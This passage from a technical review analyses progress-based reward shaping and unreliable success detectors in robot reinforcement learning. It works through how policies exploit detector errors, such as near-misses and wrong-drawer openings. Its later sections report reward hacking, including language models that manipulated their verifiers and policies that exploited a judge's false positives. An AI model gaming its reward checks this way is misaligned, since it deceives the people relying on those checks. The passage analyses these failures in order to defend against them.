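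The paper does not name the three tasks or report how many trials or training runs the ablation used. If each task had 20 trials, the gap would be more than five standard errors, so chance in the final test is unlikely to explain it. Differences between training runs are harder to rule out. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's small-view grid world, seven of ten runs with identical rewards succeeded and three failed completely.

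The full system's 85.0 per cent in the ablation is hard to reconcile with the main result. Tan and colleagues describe the three tasks as a subset of the real-world tasks. If all eight average 95.2 per cent and these three average 85.0, the other five would have to average 101 per cent. The ablation must therefore have used different training or testing conditions, perhaps a smaller training budget.

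The other rows do not contradict the theorem, because a worse potential can slow learning enough to reduce success after a limited number of attempts. Here, a worse potential also changes the success reward, since both come from the same progress estimate. If that estimate rarely reaches 0.95, the robot often gets no success reward when it completes the task, and if it reaches 0.95 too easily, the robot gets the reward for failed attempts.

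Müller and Kudenko ran a more informative comparison in simulation. They tested the same scores in both forms, alongside an unchanged success reward. An equivalent test on the robots would also need a success detector independent of the progress estimate.

Tan and colleagues do not mention terminal potentials, although their robots' attempts average only about 24 seconds, including any resets within the reported hour. Ending an episode at a time limit causes little trouble at γ = 0.98, since a final potential of 0.9 adds only 0.12 to the discounted return after 100 steps. Ending one early because of a collision or a dropped object is a greater concern if the code does not set the final potential to zero.

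### PROGRESSOR: progress as the reward and as a weight

*PROGRESSOR* uses no success reward at all. In simulation, Ayalew and colleagues replaced the environment's reward with

r = μ − 0.4H,

where μ is the predicted progress and H is the entropy of the predicted distribution, a measure of uncertainty. This is a raw progress reward with an adjustment for confidence.

The entropy penalty can outweigh progress. For a normal distribution, tripling the standard deviation lowers the reward by 0.44 per step. A scene scored at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 receives a reward of 0.85, because its entropy is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. A scene scored at 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3 receives only 0.81. The robot therefore has an incentive to stay in familiar-looking scenes as well as to advance.

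Ayalew and colleagues correct the model during training with a method they call push-back. They train it to output 0.9 times its current estimate on images from the robot's own attempts, while continuing to train it on expert recordings. Seven such corrections alone would roughly halve a score. Training on the expert recordings counteracts them where the robot's images resemble those in the recordings, so push-back mainly lowers scores for behaviour that no expert showed.

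Ayalew and colleagues collected 100 expert recordings for each of six Meta-World tasks and compared their method with five others over five training runs. Their method beat the others on most tasks. On drawer opening and hammering, it surpassed the rewards the others reached with only 10 per cent of the training budget. It also did well on door opening and inserting a peg from the side, where almost all the others failed.

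A raw progress reward can teach a robot to insert a peg. If the episode continues after insertion, the finished task keeps earning a high score. Push-back lowers the scores of other poses that the robot exploits, but it can also overcorrect. On a target-reaching task, performance peaked early and then declined, which Ayalew and colleagues tentatively attribute to the model penalising behaviour that already resembled the expert's.

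Their real-robot experiment tests a different use of progress estimates. They trained the model on about 1.29 million frames of video from EPIC-KITCHENS and did not adapt it to the robot. They then recorded 20 successful and 20 failed demonstrations for each of four tasks. In the failures, the gripper missed a drawer handle or a cup by a few centimetres, or the robot stopped pushing a block halfway to its target.

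The policy learned by imitating all 40 recordings, without practising on the robot. The method multiplied the imitation error on each frame by exp(0.1Φ), where Φ is the predicted progress, so frames with more apparent progress counted for more. As in SRPO's real-robot training, the policy cannot seek out states whose progress the model overestimates. But the weight depends on how advanced the scene looks, not on whether the action improved it, so a failed recording that stalls at high apparent progress still counts heavily.

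In tests with 20 attempts per task, the method had a higher average success rate than unweighted imitation and three other visual reward models. One of those models, GVL, which uses a vision-language model to evaluate shuffled frames, did about as well as the method at closing a drawer and moving a cup. The improvement is surprisingly large given the printed formula. If progress lies between 0 and 1, the weights range only from 1 to 1.11, so an apparently finished scene counts at most 11 per cent more than an untouched one.

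### ProgAgent: shaping without a task reward

Tan, Adineera and Kim (2026), in *ProgAgent*, apply a similar progress model to continual learning, in which a robot has to learn several tasks in turn without forgetting the earlier ones. Their reward is

γΦ(o_t) − Φ(o_(t−1)),

where o_t is the camera image at step t. They claim that this guarantees policy invariance, citing the theorem of Ng and colleagues. The formula has the right form, but no success reward appears beside it, and the published training procedure uses only this formula to compute rewards.

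Without a success reward, policy invariance is useless because there is no preference for success to preserve. If the potentials cancel exactly, every policy has a return of −Φ(o₀), so inserting the peg earns the same return as never touching it. Any preference for success must then come from imperfect cancellation or from how the learning algorithm treats individual steps.

Imperfect cancellation may well explain much of the learning. If each episode lasts T steps and the code keeps the last potential without bootstrapping, the return is γ^TΦ(o_T) − Φ(o₀). This rewards the robot for making the last image look as advanced as possible. This objective is usable, but the progress estimate again defines the task. With the peg on the rim and estimated progress at 0.9, a robot that risks losing the peg would attempt the insertion only if its chance of success were above 90 per cent.

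Two other features of the method can favour particular actions, and no policy-invariance guarantee covers either effect. The progress model changes throughout training, which can leave extra terms in the return, and PPO gives more weight to the next few steps.

Tan, Adineera and Kim tested the method on three simulated tasks from ContinualBench. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the reported spread.

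| Method | Press a button | Open a door | Close a window |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgAgent | 98.8 ± 0.4 | 73.5 ± 1.1 | 72.6 ± 1.3 |
| Online Agent | 98.5 ± 0.8 | 71.3 ± 3.2 | 68.4 ± 3.9 |
| Perfect Memory | 75.3 ± 3.1 | 72.8 ± 2.9 | 71.9 ± 3.3 |
| Rank2Reward | 43.1 ± 4.2 | 54.8 ± 3.7 | 61.7 ± 4.1 |

Perfect Memory is an idealised comparison that retrains on all past data. ProgAgent beats it by a large margin on the button task but by less than one percentage point on the door and window tasks, well within the reported spread. ProgAgent's advantage over the Online Agent, a continual-learning method, is small on two of the three tasks. Rank2Reward does much worse, but it lacks ProgAgent's mechanisms against forgetting, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the progress reward.

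The ablations remove push-back or the protection against forgetting, but none replaces the potential-based formula with another reward. The abstract mentions real-robot trials, but the paper's body reports only simulated experiments and lists transfer to physical robots as an open challenge under limitations. The study therefore offers little evidence about potential-based shaping on robots.

### Reward-Zero: a potential in name only

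Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, also use the language of potentials. Their score comes from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, so it requires no task videos. The score is

Φ(s) = 0.7 × (similarity to a description of the goal) − 0.3 × (similarity to the first image).

They pass this score through a sigmoid function σ centred on 0.7 and use it to compute the reward

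r_base + βσ(Φ)(1 + max(0, ΔΦ)),

where r_base is either the score or its change, ΔΦ is its change since the last step, and β is a weight. The sigmoid term pays a bonus at every step near apparent completion, and the last factor rewards increases without penalising decreases. Neither part has the potential-based form. With β = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that stays at Φ = 0.7 forever collects 25 from the bonus alone.

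The published settings would rarely allow such a high score. An image that perfectly matches the goal description scores only 0.7 even if it has no similarity to the first image, and images from the same camera usually have a lot in common. An image with a goal similarity of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.8 to the first image scores 0.11, which gives a bonus of about 0.001 per step. Zhang and colleagues advise setting the sigmoid's centre below the score expected at completion, but with their published values, r_base would provide most of the reward.

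They first checked the score on 24 images from six simulated episodes. It rose correctly in 13 of 18 steps between stages of completion, compared with 12 of 18 for the best methods that first described each image in words. Its speed is a more convincing advantage, at about 5 milliseconds per image instead of 2 seconds. CLIP could not follow the last part of peg insertion because the peg was only about 7 pixels wide in the image it received.

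Zhang and colleagues then added Reward-Zero to PPO and compared it with PPO on hand-written dense rewards. Their main example is a simulated four-legged robot walking to a target. The robot learned faster and more stably with Reward-Zero, but the hand-written rewards already gave it detailed guidance in both setups. The result supports Reward-Zero as an additional dense reward in simulation, but has little bearing on what happens when success is the only other reward.

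### Different rules for the last step

Three other systems combine a potential-based term with a task reward, and two of them specify what happens when an episode ends. *Event2Reward* (2026) adds β[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] to the environment's reward, with β = 1 by default. It freezes the progress model after adapting it to the task and assigns a potential of 0 to absorbing terminal states, as the theorem requires. It uses this reward in simulation and on real robots.

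*AtomicRL* (2026) handles the end of an episode differently. It divides a long task into short ones, and its potential combines the current subtask's number with the progress made within that subtask. It correctly stores this value and reuses it at the next update, so that successive terms cancel. But on the last step of an episode, even one that ends by timeout, it sets the entire shaping reward to 0.

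Setting the terminal potential to 0 gives the last step from the rim a shaping reward of −0.9, which removes the potential the robot still holds. If the code instead sets the shaping reward to 0 on that step, the robot keeps that potential.

This can favour giving up. Suppose dropping the peg ends the episode at once, while careful alignment takes 50 steps at progress 0.9 before an attempt that succeeds with probability p. With γ = 0.99 and full-strength shaping, dropping the peg earns 0. Alignment loses 0.36 in shaping rewards before the attempt, whose expected discounted reward is 0.61p. Dropping the peg is therefore better unless p is above about 0.59. With the correct terminal rule, alignment is better whenever p is above 0.

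*AtomicRL* reduces the weight of the shaping reward linearly during training, which also reduces this distortion. The robot can still learn the policy that is best under the task reward if the weight reaches 0 early enough and the robot has not stopped trying the careful approach by then.

The third system is the image-based reward model by Krack and colleagues. They used it as a potential alongside a binary success reward to train policies from scratch on eight Meta-World+ tasks, some of which PPO could already solve with the success reward alone. They say they chose the potential-based form for its guarantee. One recording shows why the guarantee is useful. In a closing task, the expert moves away from the object before coming back to close it. A model trained only on the order of the expert's frames would score the retreat as progress, whereas their model's score falls during the retreat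 and peaks at the end.

Several general reward models could fill the same role. Wang and colleagues, who compiled the dataset of errors and recoveries, describe three of them. ReWiND learns from progress labels and uses reversed recordings as examples of lost progress. RoboReward learns to score both outcomes and progress across many tasks. Robometer also compares whole recordings, so it can learn from unsuccessful ones. Some other progress models need the complete recording before they can score any frame, so they are better suited to scoring finished attempts than to potential-based shaping.

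The table compares the systems whose papers specify how they use the progress estimate. In the formulas, Φ is each system's own progress score and R is its task reward.

| System | Form used | Source of the success reward | Terminal states | Tests and main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine | R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | On real robots, progress of at least 0.95 | No rule given | 95.2% success on eight real tasks, against 68.0% without shaping |
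| *Event2Reward* | R + β[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] | Environment reward | Potential set to 0 | Simulated and real robots |
| *AtomicRL* | R plus potential-based shaping with a falling weight | Sparse task reward | Shaping reward set to 0, also at timeouts | Long manipulation tasks |
| ProgAgent | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) alone | None | No rule given | 72.6% to 98.8% success on three simulated tasks |
| Reward-Zero | Hand-written reward plus a bonus that is not potential-based | No separate success reward | No rule given | Faster learning than with the hand-written reward alone, in simulation |
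| PROGRESSOR, simulation | Progress minus 0.4 × entropy | None | No rule given | Best of six methods on most of six tasks |
| PROGRESSOR, real robot | Imitation error weighted by exp(0.1Φ) | None | Not applicable | Best average of five methods on four tasks |

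## Errors in the success signal

Because potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies under the success reward, it also preserves any ranking that the detector gets wrong.

### When a near-miss becomes the best policy

Suppose again that the robot holds the peg on the rim, at progress 0.9. It can make a real attempt, which inserts the peg with probability p, and the detector reports success for every insertion. It can also lay the peg across the hole so that it looks inserted, and the detector reports success for this near-miss with probability q. Either choice ends the episode. The expected reward is p for the attempt and q for the near-miss, so the near-miss is optimal whenever q exceeds p. Shaping subtracts 0.9 from both. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.4, the shaped returns are −0.6 and −0.5, and the optimal policy still never inserts the peg.

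A far smaller error rate is enough if the detector checks every frame. Suppose it wrongly accepts the peg on the rim in 1 per cent of frames, independently of one another. A robot that waits with the peg there will eventually get the success reward. Its expected discounted return is 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 0.50, so waiting is better than any attempt with p below 0.5.

Missed successes further reduce the false-positive rate at which a near-miss becomes the better choice. If the detector recognises a real insertion with probability r, a genuine attempt has an expected reward of only pr, and a near-miss has a higher one when q exceeds pr. With p = 0.5 and r = 0.7, pr is 0.35, so a near-miss is better even if the detector accepts it only 36 per cent of the time.

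If there are no false positives and the detector recognises the same fraction r of successes for every method, missed successes reduce the average success reward and slow learning, but do not change how the methods rank. They can change the ranking if the detector misses more successes for some methods than for others. Suppose a quick insertion works 90 per cent of the time, but the gripper blocks the camera and the detector recognises only half of these successes. A slower method works 60 per cent of the time and is always visible. The quick method receives an average reward of 0.45 and the slow one 0.6, so the robot learns the slow one.

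Errors that strike at random do less damage than errors the robot can aim for. If the detector judges each attempt once and accepts every kind of failure with the same probability f, a policy with true success rate P earns, without discounting,

f + P(r − f).

Average reward increases with the real success rate as long as r, the fraction of successes marked as successes, is greater than f, the fraction of failures marked as successes. If a fraction e of all verdicts is flipped at random, r − f equals 1 − 2e, so at e = 0.5 the average reward no longer depends on the success rate.

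Experiments with language models roughly fit this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on unreliable verifiers, describes a study in which training mostly survived flip rates of up to 40 per cent, with some delay or loss of quality, and stopped working at 50 per cent. One model collapsed at 30 per cent, so the formula does not guarantee how a particular training run will turn out. In another study, the verifier was a model that judged answers as right or wrong. Training collapsed in five of ten runs after the policy found answers that the judge wrongly accepted, and 88 per cent of those false positives were empty outputs. According to the synthesis, a policy can exploit a systematic false positive when it can reach whatever triggers it.

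### Where the signal can come from

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and finds that judgements become less credible as they are made earlier, more often and with fewer resources. For shaping, the success detector's independence from the potential also matters, because an independent detector can still withhold the success reward when the progress model is wrong.

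| Source of the success reward | Cost | Typical error | Independence from a video-trained potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | Very low, but only in simulation | The written condition omits part of the task | High |
| Separate sensor | Installation for each task | Something other than completion triggers it | High |
| Human label | A person's attention for every attempt | Hidden objects, unclear standards | High, unless the person sees only the same camera view |
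| Classifier trained for the task | Labelled successes and failures | Unfamiliar states | Partial, since it often uses the same cameras |
| General vision-language model | A fraction of a second of computing per attempt | Unclear contact, wrong object | Partial, and low if a related model supplies the potential |
| Threshold on the progress estimate | Nothing extra | Near-misses with high scores | None |

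### A threshold on the progress estimate

Robo-Dopamine uses the option in the last row, a threshold of 0.95, so that robots can learn without a person watching every attempt.

The threshold rule undoes part of what shaping achieves. Shaping kept the robot from profiting by turning the peg so that it looked inserted, a pose the model scored at 0.99. Under the threshold rule, that pose earns the same success reward as a real insertion, and since q is 1, the robot should prefer it to any insertion that can fail. Shaping also helps the robot find the pose, because the potential rises on the way to it.

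Even a progress model without errors would trigger this rule slightly early. Each annotated sub-task takes up an equal share of the progress scale. In a task with four sub-tasks, the last one covers the range from 0.75 to 1, so the estimate reaches 0.95 with a fifth of that sub-task left. This is harmless if the last sub-task is withdrawing the gripper, but not if it is pushing the peg fully into the hole.

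Tan and colleagues tested how well their model, Robo-Dopamine, judges the outcome of finished attempts, using 180 real recordings of stacking blocks, folding clothes and clearing a desktop. The recordings were split equally among successes, partial successes and failures. The 8-billion-parameter model with several camera views classified 92.8 per cent correctly, compared with 83.9 per cent for GPT-5 and 81.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a single view, Robo-Dopamine only matched GPT-5, so its lead over GPT-5 depended on the additional cameras. Tan and colleagues observe that the general models often mistook near-misses for successes.

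The test is only indirect evidence for the rule used in training. In the test, an attempt counted as a success if its final progress was above 0.8 and its average progress over the last third was above 0.6, whereas in training a single estimate of 0.95 was enough. Tan and colleagues also do not report which kinds of errors the model made, which matters because a robot can learn to exploit partial successes that are rewarded as complete. The model misjudged 13 of the 180 recordings. It accepted 22 per cent of the partial successes if all 13 errors were partial successes judged complete, but none if it only confused partial successes with failures.

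### How often detectors accept failures

Two larger evaluations from 2026 had less favourable results. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources and tested how well 13 vision-language detectors could tell whether each had succeeded. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. Random guessing scores 0.50 on this measure.

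The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. Performance depended mainly on what a viewer has to see to judge success. The detectors did well when it was enough to see which object had moved, and badly when success depended on contact. On recordings of contact-rich assembly, the category closest to the peg task, the detectors averaged 0.52 and none exceeded 0.60.

The average difference in reward between a success and a failure is r − f, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. With a perfect success signal, the difference is 1. It falls to 0.54 at a balanced accuracy of 0.77 and to 0.20 at 0.60, even in the favourable case where the errors are random.

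The errors are probably not random. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the reasoning that one model, Gemma-4-31B-it, produced before its verdicts, and found that it tended to count doubtful cases as successes. For example, it counted a bolt as inserted after the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. The inspection was informal and covered few of the errors, but one part of the benchmark measures false positives directly because it consists only of failures, 30 scripted in a kitchen. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 18 of these as successes in the main test and 13 in a rerun under different settings. RoboReward-8B, a model built to supply robot rewards, accepted all 30.

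Navasardyan and colleagues were able to compare five specialised detectors with the general models they were built from. All five scored lower, although for two the difference was negligible. Some published accuracies also overstate how well a detector works. RoboFAC-7B had a reported accuracy of 80.6 per cent on a test set in which 79.7 per cent of the attempts were failures. On a balanced set from the same source, it rejected all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes. A detector like this produces few false positives but gives the robot almost no success reward.

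Newer models are more accurate, at least in familiar settings. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained an open detector of the same name on 52,598 recordings and compared it with current commercial models. On 268 attempts by a low-cost robot arm that appears in RoboJev's training data, RoboJev reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 93.3 per cent. On 459 attempts from laboratories and robots absent from that data, the figures fell to 78.2 and 77.8 per cent. The two models are only loosely comparable because RoboJev received at least ten images per attempt and Astra four. RoboJev's computing costs are about $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts, so price is no longer much of an obstacle. Chen has not yet tested it as a reward for training.

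*RoboReward* (2026) reports, for example, that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it was meant to be placed on. The same model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. Used as success rewards, these scores would favour holding the toy above the towel and discourage opening the drawer.

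### Why a fixed test set does not bound the error

All these figures come from preselected recordings. During training, the policy's own actions determine which states the detector classifies, and the policy learns to reach rewarded states more often. If a detector's only error is to classify one pose as a success, and that pose makes up 0.1 per cent of the test recordings, its measured accuracy is 99.9 per cent. But if the robot learns to produce that pose on every attempt, the detector will be wrong on every attempt.

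*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured a less extreme version of this effect. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet with the drawer above it already partly open. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and pulled the upper drawer further open instead in 14.1 per cent. Luo and colleagues then trained it using the success probability from Robometer, a general robot reward model, as the reward. For comparison, they trained other copies on the simulator's own measure of completion. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

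| Reward | Correct drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened, task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B's score | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator state | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Neither the success rate, which rose with all three rewards, nor the usual test of the reward model would have revealed the problem. On the initial policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. When the failure was an attempt on the wrong drawer, the success scored higher only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure was higher because 83 per cent of the failures were of other kinds, mostly attempts that achieved little and were easy to reject.

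Wrong-drawer attempts can become more common even when they score lower than successes. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training that penalises distance from the initial policy. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the initial frequency of each outcome by exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose successes score 0.80, wrong-drawer attempts 0.75 and all other failures 0.20. With β = 0.5, successes rise from 17 to 34 per cent and wrong-drawer attempts from 14 to 25 per cent, while other failures become less common. Similarly, for the robot on the rim, limited training can make the near-miss more common even if q is below p, so that an honest attempt is optimal, as long as the near-miss receives more reward than what the robot was doing before.

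The effect also appeared on a physical arm. In 120 trials per condition, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3 per cent of the time, the policies trained on Robometer 24.2 per cent, and those trained on simulator state 10.0 per cent.

Robometer's published training method also ends the episode when the model's success probability exceeds 0.6. On the drawer task, 89 per cent of wrong-drawer attempts and 73 per cent of successes passed this threshold. If passing it triggered a success reward of 1, a robot equally able to open either drawer would earn an average of 0.89 for the wrong one and 0.73 for the right one. Potential-based shaping would not change which drawer the reward favours.

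Even the success signal computed from simulator state can be wrong in this experiment. The condition checks only the middle drawer, so a robot that opens a second drawer as well still counts as successful. Such omissions are at least easy to find by reading the condition, whereas a neural network used to detect success can't be checked this way.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports more drastic failures when vision-language models supply the entire reward. Robots trained from scratch on scores from models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro learned to look successful without doing the task. Those scores rated progress rather than success, but a success signal made by thresholding them would have had the same errors.

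### Keeping the signal independent

The easiest precaution is a stricter threshold. *VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model asked for a plain yes or no judged too many robot attempts successful. Accepting an attempt only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives. This works when false successes score lower than real ones. It would help little with attempts on the wrong drawer, which scored higher than real successes more often than not in one experiment by Luo and colleagues. In that case, a higher threshold would tend to remove real successes first.

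A separate sensor can supply evidence that the camera lacks. Suppose a camera and a contact switch at the bottom of the hole each accept 90 per cent of insertions and 30 per cent of near-misses, with independent errors. If the success reward requires both to accept, the robot gets it for 81 per cent of insertions and 9 per cent of near-misses. An insertion is then nine times as likely to be rewarded as a near-miss, compared with three times for either sensor alone. The errors may not be independent, however, and a robot might find a way to press the switch with its finger. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists triggering a sensor without completing the task as a typical form of reward hacking. There is little direct evidence for the benefit of a second sensor. Four of the sources in FailBench include force or sound recordings, but Navasardyan and colleagues tested the detectors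 on images alone.

A second, separately trained detector helps less than it would if its errors were independent of the first's. In FailBench, a vote among the three best detectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. Given their individual scores, the vote would have scored more than 0.80 if their errors had been independent. On contact-rich assembly it scored only 0.55, presumably because the contact was not visible to any of the three. Robometer and RoboReward-8B are also separate models, yet both rewarded the wrong drawer.

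Changing the images a detector sees can help more than adding another detector. Luo and colleagues re-rendered each simulated attempt with every object the instruction did not name returned to its original place, then scored the new images. Pulling the upper drawer, the wrong one, then earned no extra reward. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on simulator state. The method needs no labels, but it requires a scene that a computer can re-render, and it addresses only errors involving the wrong object. When the right object is in the wrong position, such as a peg lying across the hole, cropping the image to the region that decides the outcome gave small gains in FailBench, from 0.773 to 0.797 for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 0.567 to 0.591 on contact-rich assembly.

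Another precaution is to require the final state to last, for example by requiring the detector to report success for two seconds after the gripper has let go and moved away. This would prevent false successes from a single misjudged frame or from a toy held above the towel, since the toy would fall when released. It would not catch a peg lying stably across the hole, because the detector would make the same mistake in every frame. Wan and colleagues describe formal languages for writing such timed conditions precisely, though a program still needs reliable measurements to check them.

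The rule that Tan and colleagues applied to their 180 recordings included a condition of this kind, but they did not report results without it. With this rule, two older progress models, GVL and VLAC, classified only 37.2 and 33.9 per cent of the recordings correctly, about as well as guessing among three categories. Tan and colleagues attribute this mainly to noisy scores that failed to meet the condition when a hand hid the object.

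Having people check claimed successes addresses the false positives directly and can take little work. On the drawer task, about half of all claimed successes involved the wrong drawer, judging by the initial policy's success rate and the acceptance rates from Robometer's test, if those rates apply to that policy. Someone who checked ten random claims before training would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the problem. Detecting rarer errors requires a larger sample. Even if 50 random claims are all real, the share of false ones could still be as high as 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

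The auditor needs a better view than the detector has. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2017 case in which people judged a simulated grasping robot from a single camera angle. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Ordinary recordings can also be inconclusive. In 65 of the 200 community videos labelled for Chen, the labeller could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. An auditor can avoid much of this difficulty by inspecting the actual scene, or at least a second camera view.

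One audit before training is not enough, because the policy makes different kinds of attempts as it learns. *Checking the Checkers* describes language models that tried to manipulate their verifier, failed, gave up and later succeeded, most readily when legitimate reward was scarce. A robot that rarely inserts the peg is in a similar position. When p is small, a near-miss earns more on average than a real attempt, even if the detector only sometimes accepts it. Audits therefore matter most on hard tasks and early in training, and they should use claims from the current policy.
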